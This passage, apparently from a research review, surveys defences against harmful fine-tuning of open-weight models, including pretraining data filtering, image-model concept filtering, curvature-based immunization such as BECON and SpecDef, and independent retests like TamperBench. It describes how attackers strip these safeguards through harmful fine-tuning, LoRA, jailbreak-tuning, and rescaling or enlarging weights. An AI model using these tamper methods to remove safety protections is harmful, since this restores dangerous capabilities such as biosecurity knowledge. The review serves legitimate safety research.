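O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the fine-tuner already has suitable text. That text may cost more than the computing. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that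 collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. They did not test how well a cheaper, worse collection would work.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Most of these sequences are freely available in public databases. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, with a greater effect in larger models, but hardly affected predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences brought average performance back to the unfiltered model's level. This cost more for larger models, but less than $80 of computing even for the largest.

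Fine-tuning may restore some of the lost ability without the missing data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it also got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, but the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

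Developers have looked for ways to make relearning slower. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. A model can learn from small fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

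In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also use some of the removed documents in training, taking one step that raises the model's loss on medical text after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps. Zheng and Yeh ruined a finished image model when they raised its loss. Raising the loss at intervals during pretraining did little general damage, although it made the largest model slightly worse at biology than document filtering did. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

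| Parameters (millions) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model needed 20 times as much text to relearn the material, two million tokens instead of a hundred thousand, and the advantage grew with model size. Two million tokens is still only about 20 novels' worth of text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted relearning through hundreds of millions. Much of the difference probably comes from how relearning was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up the vocabulary and style, well before it knows enough to answer questions correctly. The suppressed models were also much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues'.

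### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

Filtering gave less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-release tests of how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model, and also examines the effect of filtering. OpenAI had reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After both were trained to stop refusing, they scored about the same on biology. The researchers conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

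The simplest explanation is that half of the data remained. If several documents state the same fact, the model may still learn it after every second one is removed. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove the whole subject and accepted the loss of many harmless documents.

The comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini is also much weaker evidence than theirs. The two models are separate products that may differ in many ways besides their biology data, and any of these differences could hide an effect of filtering. Some of OpenAI's biology tests also require the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which a model that reasons well might do with permitted textbook knowledge. Casper and colleagues suspect that implementation details matter, but developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how.

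Wallace and colleagues saw some hope in their result, because if cutting the data made little difference, training gpt-oss on more biology text might not help an attacker much either. They did not test this by putting the filtered-out documents back.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report an intermediate result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered out information about the same four classes of weapon and trained models from scratch. On a test of harmful knowledge, the model's margin over random guessing shrank by a third, while the model kept its useful abilities.

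### Pictures of children

For image models, the most urgent proposal concerns sexual images of children. Removing known abuse images from the training set is necessary but not enough, because a model that has learned about children and adult sexual content separately may combine them. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend against including both images of children and adult sexual content in the same dataset. Earlier filters removed either too much or too little. Nichol and colleagues excluded all pictures of people, which prevented their model from generating people, while Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce sexual images even though its developers had filtered them from its training data.

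Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested removing pictures of children from training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they studied a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses. They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. In one collection, the best method found 94% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of those without. In a collection of billions, a 6% miss rate would leave millions of pictures of children.

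They then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two collections. With a filtered model, a user needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting an image of a child wearing glasses, though the children looked several years older than those from the unfiltered model. After the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, a user needed no more attempts with one of them than with its unfiltered counterpart, and one more attempt with the other. Fine-tuning a model to depict one particular child worked as well with filtering as without it.

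A better detector would not solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion released before a certain Pokémon character existed. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. The character's name contains the Spanish word for kitten, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85 of 100. They conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

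One cartoon character is a narrow test, but the result fits the purpose of fine-tuning image models. DreamBooth, for example, was designed to teach a model a subject it has never seen, such as a particular dog. The stranger who copies Ida already has 20 of her drawings, so it hardly matters whether the company trained on them too. In biology the missing material might cost thousands of dollars to collect, whereas Ida has posted hers online to attract work.

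Filtering also had side effects. One of the filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of its pictures of playgrounds had contained children. Prompts for a woman or a mother tended to produce younger women.

### Facts and habits

Filtering has worked worst for behaviour that requires little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues. After safety training, some of the filtered models were easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

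These experiments suggest that filtering pretraining data works better against harmful knowledge than against harmful propensities. A fact about a virus is specific and appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Rudeness, or willingness to answer a harmful request, requires no special facts. A model can assemble an insult from words that appear in harmless text, and a fine-tuner needs to supply only a few examples of the desired attitude. A model that has seen no toxic text may also be worse at recognising it, and so at avoiding it.

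Rathi and Radford's experiments offer some support. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model pretrained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the others. They attribute this to the model only having to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction doesn't help with toxicity, because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in other contexts in the training data. It also doesn't help within medicine, where their filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Filtering out whole documents did not bring the same benefit, and the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

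The distinction is still a hypothesis. Casper and colleagues report success in removing knowledge of entire fields of science or engineering, but not of narrower scientific topics. A narrow filter leaves related material in place, and a model may be able to use it to work out some of what is missing.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the passage, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The researchers note that people who can find the passage could also read it themselves, which limits what they gain from the model. They may gain more if the model can reason about the passage better than they can. O'Brien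 has warned that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models improve.

Much of the knowledge that filtering removes also has good uses. Text on how viruses spread helps vaccine developers, and Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate offensive hacking from defensive security. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could filter the training data and let trusted users search a restricted database. The publisher of an open-weight model can't separate its users this way. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers confine the sensitive knowledge to a small set of weights during pretraining, then delete those weights from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

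Filtering text can take little compute, but filtering images takes more. Creţu and colleagues needed eight data-centre graphics cards for nine days to label 34 million images, after rejecting a more accurate detector that needed too much compute. Correcting a mistake takes even more. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only after a long training run that the filter missed something, and may then have to start again. A developer who learns of a new hazard after pretraining can try TAR on the finished model, whereas filtering would mean training a new one.

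## What theory says about blocking or slowing fine-tuning

Experiments can test only the attacks that researchers think of, but a fine-tuner can try others. A theorem could cover a class of attacks, including untried ones, if its assumptions hold. Most of the theory on protected weights concerns how many training steps a fine-tuner needs and whether a developer can raise that number before release.

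### How curvature sets the pace

The usual starting point is gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and at least some curvature in every direction. Write σ_max for the curvature in the steepest direction and σ_min for the curvature in the shallowest. Their ratio, κ = σ_max/σ_min, is the condition number. A round bowl has a κ of 1, and a long, narrow valley has a large κ. If θ* is the lowest point and the fine-tuner uses a suitable fixed learning rate (the number that scales each step), then after t steps

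$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^{*}\rVert^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta^{*}\rVert^2$$

With κ = 10, the bound on the squared distance shrinks by a tenth at each step and reaches a hundredth of its starting value after about 44 steps. With κ = 1,000, the same reduction takes about 4,603 steps. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, because above 2/σ_max each step along it lands farther from the minimum than it started. When κ is large, a rate that small barely moves the weights in the flattest direction.

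### Making the harmful task ill-conditioned

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* uses this bound to design a protection. The fine-tuner in its analysis trains only a linear classifier on the model's features, so the developer can calculate the curvature exactly. If X holds the harmful examples and the matrix θ turns inputs into features, the table of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, is

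$$H = \theta^{\top} X^{\top} X\,\theta$$

The developer looks for a θ that raises κ for the harmful task and lowers it for the ordinary one. No such θ exists if the two datasets vary most along the same directions, ranked in the same order.

In a test on house data, the ordinary task was predicting plot size, and predicting sale price stood in for the harmful task. The method multiplied the harmful task's κ by 19 and cut the ordinary task's to about a twentieth of its original value. A version of IMMA raised both, by factors of 7 and 3.5 respectively. In tests on image classifiers, with recognising car models as the harmful task, κ rose 2.4-fold in one network and 7.9-fold in another. The first network's accuracy on its ordinary task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the second's rose by a percentage point.

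According to the bound, multiplying κ by 19 multiplies the number of steps by about 19. That is a small obstacle, since linear classifiers are among the models that need the least compute to train. The bound also applies only to gradient descent, and there are other ways to fit a linear model. The guarantees that κ will rise for one task and fall for the other cover each adjustment separately, but training makes both at once.

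### Why a slow bound doesn't prove slow learning

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, from November 2026, raises the more basic objection that the inequality is an upper bound on how far the fine-tuner still has to go, so weakening the bound doesn't force fine-tuning to be slow.

A loss with two weights shows the problem. Let the loss be ½(1000a² + b²), so that κ is 1,000, and start at a = b = 1, where the loss is 500.5. One step with a learning rate of 1/1000 takes a to 0 and b to 0.999, which cuts the loss by 99.9%, to about 0.5, although the bound alone would suggest thousands of steps. Training is slow only if the model starts on the valley floor, for instance at a = 0 and b = 1, where the gradient has a length of 1 instead of about 1,000.

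To show that learning is slow, a developer needs a lower bound on the remaining loss. Under the same assumptions, with learning rate η and lowest possible loss L*, each step satisfies

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^{*} \ \ge\ L(\theta_t)-L^{*}-\eta\left(1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}\eta}{2}\right)\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert^2$$

One step can therefore lower the loss by at most about η times the squared length of the gradient. High curvature keeps η small, but the harmful gradients have to be small as well.

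A small gradient could also mean that the model has already learned the harmful task. If the loss on that task is strongly convex, it exceeds its minimum by at most the squared length of the gradient divided by 2σ_min. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a σ_min of 1, the loss would be within 0.005 of its minimum. With a σ_min of 0.0001, the gap could be as large as 50. The gradient can be small while the loss is far above its minimum only if σ_min is low, which is also one way to get a large κ.

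The paper's method, BECON, tries to meet both conditions in language models. During protective training, it takes a small trial step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises any improvement. Calculating κ for billions of weights is impossible in practice, so BECON splits the harmful examples into small groups and measures the gradient for each. It then lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest. Lengthening any harmful gradient conflicts with keeping these gradients small, so the developers have to balance the terms.

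### BECON's tests

The developers first tested BECON for fine-tuning services, using 1,000 uploaded examples, a fifth of them harmful. Across three models and three tasks, BECON had the lowest share of harmful answers in eight of nine combinations. For Llama 2 trained on school mathematics, the share was 3.7% with BECON, 9.1% with Booster and 23.9% with ordinary safety training. A direct adaptation of the earlier condition-number method gave 27.8%, worse than no immunization.

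Tests that removed parts of BECON partly supported its theory. On the mathematics task, the full method did clearly better than the κ terms alone, which left 20.1% of answers harmful, or the gradient term alone, which left 10.4%. But the κ terms alone did as well as the full method on news classification, and better than the full method on mathematics with the smaller Qwen3 model. The κ terms also shorten some gradients, so it is hard to say how much of their effect comes from curvature.

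The test for open weights used only harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of Llama 2's answers that were harmful after different numbers of passes through those examples.

| Protection | 5 passes | 20 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 55.8 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 30.0 | 59.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 24.3 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 |

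These results come from single runs. When the developers repeated the 20-pass attack with three random seeds, RepNoise averaged 32.3% and BECON 25.6%, so RepNoise's 15.7% was mostly luck. Booster, which is not based on a theory of curvature, did slightly better than BECON at five of the six training lengths. Curvature control therefore seems to add little when the attacker trains only on harmful data.

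The developers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. That fits the lower bound, which depends on the gradient at every point the fine-tuner passes through, whereas BECON flattens the loss only around the released weights. BECON did better in a short test of relearning from 60 examples. Afterward, a model with both ordinary unlearning and BECON's terms answered 36% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 63% for a model with ordinary unlearning alone. The protection lowered the Llama model's scores by about four points on two of four general tests and by almost nothing on MMLU.

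### Steeper weights, same outputs

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask what any method of slowing training could achieve. They start from the fastest method that uses only gradients. On a convex loss, it gets within ε of the lowest value after about

$$k = \lVert\theta_0-\theta^{*}\rVert\,\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\varepsilon}}$$

steps, where L is a cap on the curvature and can't be smaller than σ_max. This leaves a developer three ways to slow a fine-tuner down.

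To block or slow fine-tuning, the developer could put the model in a bad local minimum of the loss, which gradient descent can't leave. Such minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and some training methods escape them. The developer could also move the model further from the weights the fine-tuner wants, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push them away by raising the loss didn't work. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss surface.

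Curvature is expensive to measure, but Rosati and colleagues show that a developer can control it through the weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. In a network with one weight per layer and output cbax, the second derivative with respect to a and c is bx. Raising b from 2 to 2,000 makes that entry of the Hessian a thousand times larger. For real networks, where a block of the Hessian is a product ABC and B is a weight matrix, they prove that

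$$\sigma_{\max}(H)\ \ge\ \sigma(A)\,\sigma_{\max}(B)\,\sigma(C)\,\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2$$

Here σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two factors, and the cosines measure how well the directions of stretching line up from one matrix to the next. If these directions are at right angles, the bound is zero and provides no guarantee, so the developer may have to alter several layers.

Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a huge factor and adds layers that compensate, so the model's outputs stay the same. For example, a model with output bax, where a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1, outputs 6, and it still outputs 6 if a becomes 2,000 and b becomes 0.003. If a fine-tuner wants an output of 5 and uses half the squared error as the loss, with a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves the original model's output to 5.87 but the altered model's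 output to about −40,000. A much smaller learning rate would avoid this, so SpecDef relies on making the required rate so small that the updates no longer have any numerical effect.

The formula for k, like the earlier bound, gives a number of steps that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a larger k doesn't by itself prove that learning will be slow. In the experiments, a moderate multiplier sometimes sped up training, because the gradients were larger and the steps hadn't yet become unstable, but large multipliers did hinder training. Altering ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds, and in tests on a smaller model, general scores changed by at most one point. On a version of Stable Diffusion with nudity erased, LoRA fine-tuning brought an automatic detector's count of nudity back to 311 with neither defense, compared with 128 with IMMA and zero with SpecDef.

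Those successes include runs in which the model broke down. SpecDef also blocks training on any data, harmless or harmful, so it fails the one of Li and colleagues' three requirements that concerns honest users. It would block the cow photographer from the earlier example as well as the stranger copying Ida.

### How quickly the knowledge came back

Rosati and colleagues also compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences by counting the training steps a model needed to relearn enough biosecurity knowledge to answer more than 60% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. They repeated the test at several learning rates. The table shows some of the results. ELM, like RMU, is an unlearning method, and the filtered model is O'Brien and colleagues' strictest version.

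| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Steps at the lowest rate | Steps at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.2 | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | not reached in 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | not reached in 510 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | not reached in 510 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining | 40.8 | not tested | 126 |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4 | broke down within 10 | broke down within 10 |

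How well TAR appears to resist fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would have reported excellent protection, because accuracy had risen by less than two points after 510 steps. At the next rate up, accuracy passed 60% after about 126 steps.

Filtered pretraining lasted 126 steps at the highest rate, longer than the other earlier defences but far short of the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues had screened out guessable questions, and a model can pass a multiple-choice threshold without learning much biology.

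### The limit theorem

SpecDef's developers went on to prove that a determined attacker can defeat it. Their result has two parts.

The first part proves that, under certain conditions, only changes to the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit while leaving a model's outputs unchanged. The network must be a chain of weight matrices and simple non-linear functions, its inputs must have a maximum size, and the non-linear functions must not greatly magnify small changes. Standard language and image models roughly meet these conditions, with some technical additions for components such as attention.

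The second part gives the price of undoing such a change. If M is the largest singular value in the protected model, an attacker who knows what the developer did can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by making the model about k times as large. Suppose M is a million. A model three times as large brings it down to 100, and one six times as large brings it down to 10. The developer can multiply M by ten at almost no cost, but the attacker then needs only a fixed amount of extra size. In an experiment on a small language model with every layer altered, restoring normal training took between four and ten times as many parameters, depending on how strongly the developers had altered it. At the strongest setting, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That would deter a hobbyist with one graphics card but hardly a well-funded group.

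Rosati and colleagues conclude that the limit applies to any protection that works by making harmful training converge slowly, but the theorem covers only changes that raise curvature and preserve the outputs. They extend it to other methods by ruling out bad minima and greater distance. Their grounds for this are evidence that such methods have worked badly, not a proof that they can't work. The result doesn't cover protections that don't depend on slow convergence.

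They distinguish between accidental and deliberate removal of safeguards. Training a chatbot on harmless data, for instance, can accidentally weaken its refusals. Slowing training can help there, since nobody is trying to get around it. Against deliberate removal, they think this approach cannot lead to security guarantees, and they suggest looking at specialised hardware and encryption. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise calls mathematically verifiable security boundaries promising but notes that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

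### When the information is gone

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that even if a released model lacks harmful information, it is not guaranteed to relearn that information slowly. RepNoise and GIFT both rest partly on the idea that removing harmful information might work better than slowing training, and filtering pretraining data takes this idea further.

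Their counterexample is a model that calculates a feature which perfectly separates two kinds of input, then multiplies it by zero. The output is always the same, so no decoder could extract information about the input from it. But the feature is still there one layer earlier, and a single training step can change the zero to something else. The researchers prove that such a model can meet the strictest definition of removal and still recover in one step.

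They also prove that the order of training examples can change how long relearning takes without changing the information the model retains. In a model with one weight, a harmful example early in training leaves a trace that later harmless examples shrink towards zero. The sign of that trace still reveals the harmful label exactly, but relearning takes longer than if the harmful example had come last.

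More controversially, they applied the argument to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. They rescaled some weights without changing any output, then briefly fine-tuned the models on WMDP questions. Without rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%. Rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy to 69.3%. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. The researchers call the apparent resistance an artefact of how the weights happen to represent the model.

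That claim is stronger than their results support. On questions held out of training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0%, still six points below the unfiltered model, although the difference is uncertain with three runs each. The attack was also much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' and used exam questions instead of scientific papers. The experiment does undermine step counts as a measure of what filtering removed, but it doesn't show that the filtered model already contained the biological knowledge. Someone who wants more than exam answers may still have to supply that knowledge.

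### Who moves second

For perturbed works, the main theoretical problem is the order of events. Ida has to choose her perturbation before the stranger chooses a model and a training method. Let U(δ, A) be how well a fine-tuner using method A imitates pictures with perturbation δ. Ida wants U to be low and the stranger wants it to be high. Whatever U is,

$$\min_{\delta}\max_{A}\ U(\delta,A)\ \ \ge\ \ \max_{A}\min_{\delta}\ U(\delta,A)$$

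On the left, Ida commits first and the stranger responds; on the right, the order is reversed. Ida can never do better by going first, and she may do much worse. Suppose there are two perturbations and two models, and each perturbation works against only one model. Ida would always win if she knew which model the stranger would use, but she always loses because she has to publish first. MetaCloak uses a pool of surrogate models, but that pool can't include models that haven't been built yet.

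Radiya-Dixit and Hong (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, make this argument about the face-hiding tools Fawkes and LowKey. A company can defeat the tools without knowing about them, by waiting for better computer vision. A company with access to a tool can use it to train a model that resists the perturbations, or to detect the photographs that carry them. Radiya-Dixit and Hong expect no arms race of the kind common in security, because users can't change a photograph that somebody has already copied.

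A company that releases an immunized model also moves first, but it can update the protection in its next model, and anyone who wants that model has to take the update too. Ida can't do this, because the stranger can combine her old drawings with any new model. Delay still helps her somewhat, since someone who needs a book cover this month may not wait two years for a model that the perturbation doesn't affect, though a company building a database of faces can wait that long.

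### Certified unlearnability

Most perturbations come with no guarantee. Even the gradient argument behind PDM is exact only at the start of training. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) set out to prove a limit on what a classifier can learn from protected pictures.

They had found that existing unlearnable examples were fragile. A classifier trained on them recognised only about 10% of ordinary test pictures, but a small change to its weights, found with a modest number of clean pictures, raised this to nearly 80%. Because the weights of a good classifier can be this close to those of a bad one, their certificate covers a neighbourhood of weights around a surrogate classifier.

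The defender trains the surrogate on the protected pictures, makes many copies with random noise of spread σ added to the weights, and tests each copy on clean pictures. Suppose the defender wants a limit that holds with probability q, even if the centre of the noise moves by a distance of up to η. The theorem tells the defender to look at a higher percentile of the measured accuracies,

$$\bar{q} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

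where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For q = 0.9 and η equal to σ, this gives about 0.989. If 98.9% of the noisy copies score 30% or less, then around any centre within distance η, at least 90% of noisy copies will also score 30% or less. In practice the defender can test only a finite number of copies and adds a margin for sampling error. Wang and colleagues call the resulting limit the certified (q, η)-learnability.

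One advantage of the certificate is that it depends only on the classifier's final weights, not on how somebody trained it. To lower the certified limit, the researchers also trained the surrogate and the perturbation together under random changes to the weights. The resulting perturbations reduced the limit by up to 18.9% on ImageNet compared with earlier methods.

The guarantee makes a strong assumption about the final weights. It covers only what Wang and colleagues call a certifiable adversary, whose weights fall inside the certified set, and not a general adversary, whose weights could be anything. The probability q also describes random draws of weights, but a real trainer searches for good ones and could find a classifier among the 10% of draws that the certificate leaves out. Nor does the certificate cover a trainer who waits for a new architecture, because a network with a different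 design has different weights altogether.

The proof also concerns classifiers, whose success is measured by the percentage of labels they get right. Ida would need a similar limit on how closely any generator the stranger might choose could imitate her drawings.

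## Independent tests of altered weights

Most of the evidence for weight-level protection comes from its developers. When other researchers repeated the tests and changed a detail of the attack, the protection usually weakened and sometimes disappeared. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the first systematic warning of this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which retested RepNoise and TAR.

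### The same attacks, run again

Qi and colleagues tested the protected models that the developers had released, at first with the developers' own code. RepNoise's code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, so the original measurements were sound. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2.

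They found the same with TAR. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third restored accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to only about 45%. When each attack was run five times with shuffling, the best run exceeded 60% in all three cases, against roughly 70% for the model before protection. The best run matters because an attacker can try again after a bad one. These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, whereas TAR's developers had claimed resistance to as many as 5,000.

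The attacks' success also depended on the training software and settings. When Qi and colleagues replaced RepNoise's custom training program with a widely used one, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and the protected model was as easy to corrupt as the unprotected one. An attack on TAR had sometimes failed, but after a small change to the learning rate schedule, it reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy.

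That change also suggested how TAR had been working. In some of the original attacks, extremely large gradients made the loss shoot up during the first few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps damaged the model and that TAR's protection partly depended on the damage. When training avoided the unstable start, the loss fell smoothly towards zero. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen an entropy objective to avoid such a brief jump, but it apparently did not remove the problem.

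Averages can also hide failures. The TAR paper originally averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one approach on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, one of the least compute-intensive common fine-tuning methods, and both largely broke the protection. They made up a fourteenth of the average, so someone who read only the main table could have missed this.

One of the failures appeared before any fine-tuning. TAR's developers had tested its first public model on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, and it scored near the 25% expected from guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, accuracy rose above 45%. TAR's second public model no longer had this weakness, but it had become reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

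### Knowledge that harmless data brought back

If a model has lost some knowledge, training on unrelated material shouldn't restore it. Qi and colleagues trained the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model largely regained its accuracy on biosecurity questions after training on texts about knowledge its developers had wanted it to keep. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither method had removed the information, although the developers of both had described their work as removal or unlearning.

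The case is stronger for RepNoise than for TAR. If the collection that Qi and colleagues used still contained the hazardous text that Tamirisa and colleagues eventually removed, the TAR model may have relearned some of its biology knowledge from that text.

Casper and colleagues describe a wider gap between developers' claims and independent results. Developers often report that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack, even the best defences last only several hundred steps, and those that last longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. Part of the gap may come from comparing examples with steps, since 300 steps would use 9,600 examples if each step used 32. That can't explain TAR's case, however, because its developers and Qi and colleagues both counted steps.

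### Searching for the worst case

Qi and colleagues chose their variations by hand. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, automated the search. They tested 21 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other teams had protected in different ways. Each model faced nine kinds of tampering. Six trained it on harmful examples, two trained it on harmless data as a well-meaning user might, and one disturbed its internal activity without changing the weights. For every pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the result that solved

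$$\max_{a}\ \text{harm}(a)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \text{ability}(a)\ \ge\ 0.9\times \text{ability before tampering}$$

Here *a* is one combination of settings. Harm is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answers harmful requests, and ability is its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The limit is needed because a ruined model may comply with every request and still be useless. Without the limit, the search returned a version of Qwen3 8B whose accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

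The worst-case harm score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. CRL, a successor to circuit breaking, scored 0.87, close to the 0.88 of the unprotected Llama 3. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with techniques for tricking a model through its prompt. But it averaged only 0.84, compared with 0.81 for ordinary LoRA training on harmful examples, so an attacker gains little from the specialised method.

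TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the protected models. But it also greatly weakened the model, which even before tampering answered only about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 45% for the unprotected one. About 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The limit on lost ability is relative to each model's starting score, so the attacker had to preserve only nine-tenths of an already low score. A bad actor might therefore get less from the tampered TAR model than its harm score of about 0.76 suggests. However, the benchmark measures refusals, which Tamirisa and colleagues had found harder to protect than hazardous knowledge.

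In smaller tests with 30 trials per attack, larger models were no safer. Ordinary LoRA training on harmful examples brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models, using the settings recommended by the defence's developers. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected score on two of the three models. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL ruined the Llama models' general ability, yet those models' average harm scores reached at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

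### Where a tuned defence helped

Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a shorter attack in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. They tuned Booster and a version of TAR against this attack, then let the attacker search again for its own best settings. Tuned Booster cut the harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3. The tuned TAR version cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-trained version of Llama 3. In five of six cases, tuning also reduced the damage to the model's ability.

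The 0.07 is impressive because it held after the attacker adjusted to the defence. It is most relevant to a fine-tuning service, or to a user whose data happens to contain a few harmful examples. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher. CRL's results are similar. After fine-tuning on harmless data, its harm score averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model, but CRL made no difference against malicious attacks.

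In the abstract of their benchmark paper posted in February 2026, Hossain and colleagues called a defence named Triplet "a leading alignment-stage defense". In the abstract of the conference version, published in August, they identified no leading defence and reported that current defences largely fail. The benchmark covers only defences based on refusal, so its results don't extend to models that lack harmful knowledge because their pretraining data was filtered.

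### Measuring the whole run

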